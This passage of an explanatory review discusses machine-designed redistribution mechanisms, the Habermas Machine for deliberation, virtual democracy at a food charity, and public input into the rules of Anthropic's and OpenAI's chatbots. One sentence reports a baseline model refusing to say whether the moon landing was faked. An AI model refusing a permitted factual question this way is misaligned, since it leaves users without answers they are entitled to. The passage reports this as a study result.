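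The game also leaves out much of what makes redistribution controversial. People disagree about taxes partly because they disagree about how others came by their money, but the researchers assigned endowments at random, so no player had earned, inherited or stolen anything. Players also voted on a single issue. In a real election, voters may accept a tax they dislike from a party whose health policy they like, and a machine that maximises votes on taxes alone would not account for this.

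Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider this less serious in their game because most players are disadvantaged, as most people are in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the score that the machine maximises, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

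The game already had one such protection, because the machine could not touch the coins that players kept. The mechanism that favoured the three poorer players failed because the rich player could keep money out of the fund, which hurt the others. A real government can tax people who would prefer not to contribute, and a minority with nothing to withhold cannot protect itself this way.

The penalty for small contributions would also be much harsher outside the game. Every player received new coins each round and could always contribute half of them, so anyone who gave less had chosen to. In a real economy, some people contribute little because they are ill, disabled or caring for a child. A rule that returned almost nothing to them might still win a vote if most voters were healthy. The players never had to consider such people, so their votes cannot justify applying the rule to them.

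### Learning taxes and other policies

The review by Tacchetti and colleagues covers similar attempts to use machines to design auctions, taxes and other economic rules. In one project, the AI Economist, simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a machine set their taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The machine chose tax rates above 50 percent at every income, and up to 80 percent for people on low incomes. The reviewers think few governments would consider such a policy, and give it as an example of why simulated citizens need to behave like real ones.

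A machine that relies on imitating people needs a good model of how they will respond to its mechanism, but nobody can record those responses until the mechanism exists. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with a method called HCMD-zero. They start with a mechanism that divides the fund at random, then have people play two games under it and vote for the one they preferred. Next, they train a new mechanism on simulations of these players and repeat the process with new people. After about seven cycles, the mechanism was more popular than strong rivals designed by people. The method also partly answers the objection to Hauser's claim, because the researchers no longer have to choose an opponent, although they still choose the game and the players.

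Both methods are vulnerable to strategic behaviour, because people who know that a machine will learn from them could act differently during training to influence the final rule. This hardly matters when the prize is a few pounds, but a real tax system would give wealthy people and companies a strong reason to try.

Tacchetti and colleagues agree with much of the criticism. They write that training on votes captures "only a limited version of democracy", one that lacks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, and they do not think machine-designed mechanisms are ready for real-world use.

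### A shared pool that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round, regardless of how the last one went. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead studied a shared pool that can run out, as a fishery can. The pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a mechanism gives part of the pool to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200 units.

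Suppose the mechanism hands out the whole pool of 200 units, 50 to each player. If each returns half, the pool has 1.4 × 100 = 140 units in the next round. To restore it to 200, the players have to return about 143 units, or 71 percent of what they received. Each player would earn more in that round by returning nothing and leaving the others to replenish the pool.

The researchers compared simple mechanisms in games of up to 40 rounds. When everyone received an equal share, people took advantage of each other's generosity and only 5 percent of games lasted to the end. When shares were proportional to what players had returned in the previous round, 60 percent lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return from then on.

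A machine trained on simulated players found a better policy. It adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool and cut off players who returned too little, but soon let them back in. With human players, 65 percent of its games lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players. Total earnings were about 150 percent higher than under proportional shares. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of almost 0.4 (0 means everyone earns the same).

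This machine maximised the players' total earnings rather than their votes, so the researchers had to decide what counted as success. Their choice caused little conflict here, because the policy made the players both richer as a group and more equal than proportional shares did. In other games, researchers might have to choose between higher total earnings and greater equality.

The researchers then figured out how the machine's policy worked and wrote a simpler version they could explain. The simpler version sustained the pool equally well and was more popular with players. People may therefore be able to benefit from machine learning without accepting a rule they cannot understand. A machine can search for a good policy, and people can then restate it as a rule that a legislature could debate.

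*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to a network of simulated individuals, each with a local pool. The machine has to encourage cooperation solely by deciding how each pool's resources are shared among neighbours.

### Drafting statements that a group will endorse

Votes on a finished rule leave out the discussion that Sætra and colleagues consider essential. Another DeepMind project was designed to support such discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system of language models that reads people's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement for the whole group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher.

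In a typical session, five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings, then shows the group the winning statements. People rank these and write criticisms of the top one, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised versions.

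Under the voting rule, unlike Borda count, near copies of a statement cannot change the result. A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, reports that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. As in Democratic AI, the human competitors were amateurs, so a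 professional mediator might have done better.

Discussion through the machine also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one person switching in every fifth group. Agreement also rose in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement, but not in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. This suggests that mediation changed people's minds, whoever wrote the statement.

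The researchers also tested whether the machine ignored minorities. On average, 29 percent of a group held the minority view. The researchers measured how far each statement leaned to either side, and found that minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Averaging people's preference weights, by contrast, gives a strongly opposed minority less than its share. Although minorities influenced the wording of the statements, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

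Most participants were online volunteers, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population, and agreement rose by a similar amount. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that these shifts happened because the machine's statements favoured one side. But unlike members of a real citizens' assembly, participants heard no expert testimony. The system also does not check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may agree on a statement that repeats them.

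Critics have questioned the aim more than the statistics. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises other objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus, so a machine that maximises agreement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the goal and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that such technical solutions can take the politics out of political questions.

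Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse the statement because they consider the process fair. This answers part of Volpe's objection. But people deciding whether to build a prison need more than an accurate description of their disagreement, and the experiments did not ask anyone to make a binding decision.

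Using the system with large groups also raises practical problems. The essay on AI mediation warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence on the result. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save time, much as Noothigattu and colleagues' preference models could vote without consulting anyone again. But people who send a representative do not hear the other side's arguments themselves, so they have less opportunity to change their minds.

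## Public input into the rules of working AI systems

The votes in DeepMind's experiments affected at most a few pounds of prize money. Other researchers have collected people's judgements to guide systems that organisations run, first at a food charity and later at two AI companies.

### Models that vote on food donations

The charity 412 Food Rescue takes calls from shops and caterers with surplus food, finds a food pantry or shelter to receive it, and asks volunteers to drive it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher has to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would help people in greater need, but volunteers might have to drive further.

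Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year asking the people involved how to balance the two. They worked with three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

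Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients. The recipients varied on eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation, which the researchers had chosen after earlier interviews. The researchers left out each organisation's type and address so that prejudice about its clients would not affect the answers. They then fitted a preference model to each person's answers, using the same kind of formula as Noothigattu and colleagues.

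Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons. At the end, 15 people saw graphs of their two models, the rule they had written and the model fitted to their comparisons. They went through the cases where the two disagreed and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fitted models were about 90 percent accurate. In *WeBuildAI*, the fitted models predicted only 83 percent of answers on average across 50 new comparisons, with a range of 56 to 94 percent for individual participants. The rules that participants wrote themselves predicted 78 percent on average.

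People did not always prefer the more accurate model. The director of a shelter chose his own rule, which matched 76 percent of his answers, over a fitted model that matched 90 percent, because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. One employee wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but she gave more weight to travel time when comparing cases because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it was more practical. Even people who knew the subject well gave different answers to different methods, which the researchers would have missed if they had used only one method.

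### Virtual democracy

Kahng and colleagues call this approach virtual democracy. Software predicts how each person would rank the options in a new case, then combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues' system for cars is an early version, but uses a single summary model to save time. The charity can wait a few seconds, so all 23 models rank the eligible organisations for every donation.

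The researchers combined these rankings by Borda count, which Kahng and colleagues recommend because it is robust to prediction errors. Faulty predictions move an organisation up in some people's rankings and down in others', and these errors mostly cancel out when the points are added up. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that Borda count puts them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also constructed elections in which rules that follow majorities, such as Copeland's, would probably get the order wrong despite substantial margins.

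The proof assumes that errors are random and independent between voters, but models of the same kind can share an error. For example, a weighted sum may score organisations steadily higher as their size increases, even when the person does not care about size. Several participants rejected their fitted models because they included rules like this.

The charity's votes also did not count equally. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and their suggestions averaged 46 percent of the votes for employees, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Each of the three employees therefore had more votes than all six donors together. By a standard statistical formula, 23 votes with these weights average out independent errors only about as well as 12 equal votes.

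Researchers have since applied virtual democracy to other questions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) returns to the Moral Machine but treats whole countries as the voters, because individual visitors gave too few answers to model accurately. This improves the predictions but hides disagreement within each country.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the idea to government policy. Volunteers chose between random pairs of policy proposals, and language models trained on their answers predicted individual choices better than party loyalties alone could. Adding these predictions to a sample of voters also gave a more accurate estimate of the whole population's preferences. These results make the method promising for improving opinion polls, but they do not show that citizens would accept a model's vote in place of their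 own.

### What happened to the donations

Lee and colleagues tested the voting models on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The table compares where dispatchers sent the food with where the models would have sent it.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
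| Gini coefficient (0 means equal numbers of donations) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations still more evenly (a Gini coefficient of 0.32), but would not have directed them to poorer areas. The shorter distances suggest that much of the supposed conflict between fairness and efficiency came from the dispatchers, who tended to remember organisations they had used recently and so overlooked others that were nearer and needier.

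These gains come from a simulation and may overstate what the models would achieve in practice. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or did not take the type of food on offer, but a real organisation may also turn the donation down or not answer the phone. The simulation also had no dispatcher, whereas the real tool would show a dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked organisations and leave the choice to them. Nearly all the participants approved of keeping a person in charge, because a dispatcher may know things that are not in the data.

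All participants said the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, four of them because they had seen how hard the decisions were. Employees also discovered that some of them had been favouring large organisations and others medium-sized ones. They learned, too, that volunteers cared less about driving time than the employees had assumed.

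One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still thought the algorithm was fair. These reactions are encouraging but hard to generalise from, because the participants had volunteered and met the researchers repeatedly. One donor, for example, thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had come to trust the people building it.

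In 2019 the researchers said their next step was a trial in daily operations. Dispatchers later received a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, according to *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* by Food Rescue Hero, the organisation behind the charity's software. The tool grew out of research with Lee and also gives dispatchers a ranked list, but Food Rescue Hero does not mention votes or models of individual people. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have not received a donation for a while.

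The charity's employees had weighted those two factors most heavily. Donors, volunteers and recipient organisations had given need about as much weight as distance, but the tool does not use figures on food insecurity because they are not available everywhere its partners work. This is a good practical reason, but the result is closer to what the staff wanted than to what a vote among the 23 models would have produced.

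Ridge, in *People over algorithms*, reports that donations to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because sites that do unusually badly in one period tend to recover in the next. The charity's lead dispatcher also credits the tool with spreading donations to newer and underserved organisations. Public input seems to have contributed to a useful change, but the evidence does not show that virtual democracy ever decided where the charity's donations went.

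### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Unlike a food charity, a company whose language model answers questions from millions of people cannot find most of the people its decisions affect, so it has to choose a sample. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot.

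The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. But the researchers invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted many useless answers. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. However, far fewer people read and talk about AI than have heard of it, and people who avoid the subject may want different rules.

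Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant material, 275 statements remained.

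To choose among these, the researchers first had software divide participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. Suppose that one group is exactly twice as large as the other, and consider two invented statements:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
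|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Statement B | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 |

Statement A has more support overall, but statement B has the higher score because it appeals to both groups. The cut-off was 0.723, so only statement B would have entered the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, since a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 percent of each group to reach the cut-off. But this requirement does not protect a minority that the software did not detect. If people with disabilities made up a tenth of both groups, a statement they all rejected could still pass easily.

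The method also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes. One of the resulting principles is to choose the answer with "the most good qualities", which gives the model no guidance. Huang and colleagues conclude from the high level of agreement that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. They may be right, but, as they acknowledge, people often agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

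### Turning statements into training

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses a written list of principles. The model produces two answers to a prompt that invites something harmful, and a language model judges which answer better fits one of the principles. Training then rewards answers like the preferred ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the individual choices of paid raters.

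The researchers first merged similar statements, then reworded them to fit the training method. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response, which loses very little. Other statements changed more:

- Participants proposed that AI should never control humans. The final principle favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". A ban thus became a comparison, and if both answers try to control the user, training rewards the milder one.
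- One participant wrote that AI should "only be used as a tool for good". This seems to be addressed to the people who use AI, but the researchers merged it into a principle about how the AI itself behaves.
- Moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. A company could still have treated it as a request for a new feature.

The researchers counted each idea once, however many people had proposed it, and gave no extra weight to the principles with the most support. They set the cut-off to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, mainly so that the training method would work without changes. They did not ask what the model should do when two principles conflict. The public wanted answers that are as helpful and as law-abiding as possible, and the model has to resolve any conflict between the two. Geisslinger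 and colleagues faced the same problem with their principles for cars, but readers can see the weights in their cost function.

### What the public's model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

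The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability. The researchers think the principle about disability may explain the large difference on disability. But they trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance between models trained on the same text.

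People who compared the models in conversation noticed little difference. The largest gap was 22 points on a rating scale, so raters would prefer one model's answers about 53 percent of the time. It is unclear which model this gap favors, because the researchers call the score harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table.

Following people's rules is different from copying their opinions. On a test based on opinion polls, the public's model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model at reflecting the views of each American political group. This is probably because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined more often to give political opinions. In the Moral Machine studies, any distance from people's average answers counts as a failure, but here the distance may have come from doing what people asked.

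The model trained on the public's constitution answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The researchers could not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this was still an open question for models trained on constitutions. The model was an experiment, but Anthropic later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024.

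### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for other people's experiments in collecting public input on how AI should behave. By February 2025 it was running its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people, as it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a further study. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

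People agreed with the language model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure does not show that people agree with the Model Spec to that extent. OpenAI points out that the language model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document. It might have agreed with people nearly as often without seeing the Model Spec, and having it rank the answers that way would show how much of the agreement comes from the written rules.

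OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read people's answers and wrote the proposals, and a language model checked them against the reasons people gave. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but the second method would not work with a million participants because no researcher could read all their answers.

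OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, a summary on a news site, reports that the company adopted a change on political content for broad audiences, but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people.

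OpenAI is cautious about political content because participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to think about large-scale persuasion. This is a fair point, since someone who sees no harm in one tailored political message may object to a million of them, just as a driver may approve of a single manoeuvre without wanting every car to make it. But the study's design created this problem, and OpenAI could have described the wider risk to participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them.

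In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* again listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how it behaves. The 2025 study could serve only a much smaller aim, because OpenAI had said at the time that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec, especially those that no user or developer can override.

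### Who controls the result

In all three projects, the organisation that ran the system kept the final say, but participants had different degrees of control over how others interpreted their answers.

| | 412 Food Rescue | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 23 stakeholders | 1,002 Americans who followed AI | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries |
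| Who chose the questions | Researchers, after interviews | Researchers and participants | OpenAI |
| Who turned answers into rules | Software and participants | Researchers | Researchers and a language model |
| Did participants check the result? | Yes, their own models | No | No |
| Who had the final say | The charity's dispatchers | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Only the charity's participants could see what the software had inferred from their answers and choose a different version. This took several hours of each person's time and a year of the researchers' work. A company could not afford to repeat this with a million users, but either company could have asked its participants whether the finished rules matched what they had meant. A second vote on 95 ideas or a handful of proposed changes would have cost little compared with training a model.

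None of the projects gave participants a say in whether the organisation should build the system. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out decisions about how a company is run, and worry that it could distract from those decisions. For example, an agreed rule about politeness has little effect on what a company sells or how quickly it releases a new model.

Huang and colleagues published the statements, votes and calculations, so anyone can recompute the scores and object to how particular statements were merged or reworded. OpenAI published its participants' answers, so other researchers can draft their own proposals from them. But neither dataset shows how a model behaves after training. Participants can trace a statement to the written rule, but they need a separate test to find out whether the model follows it.
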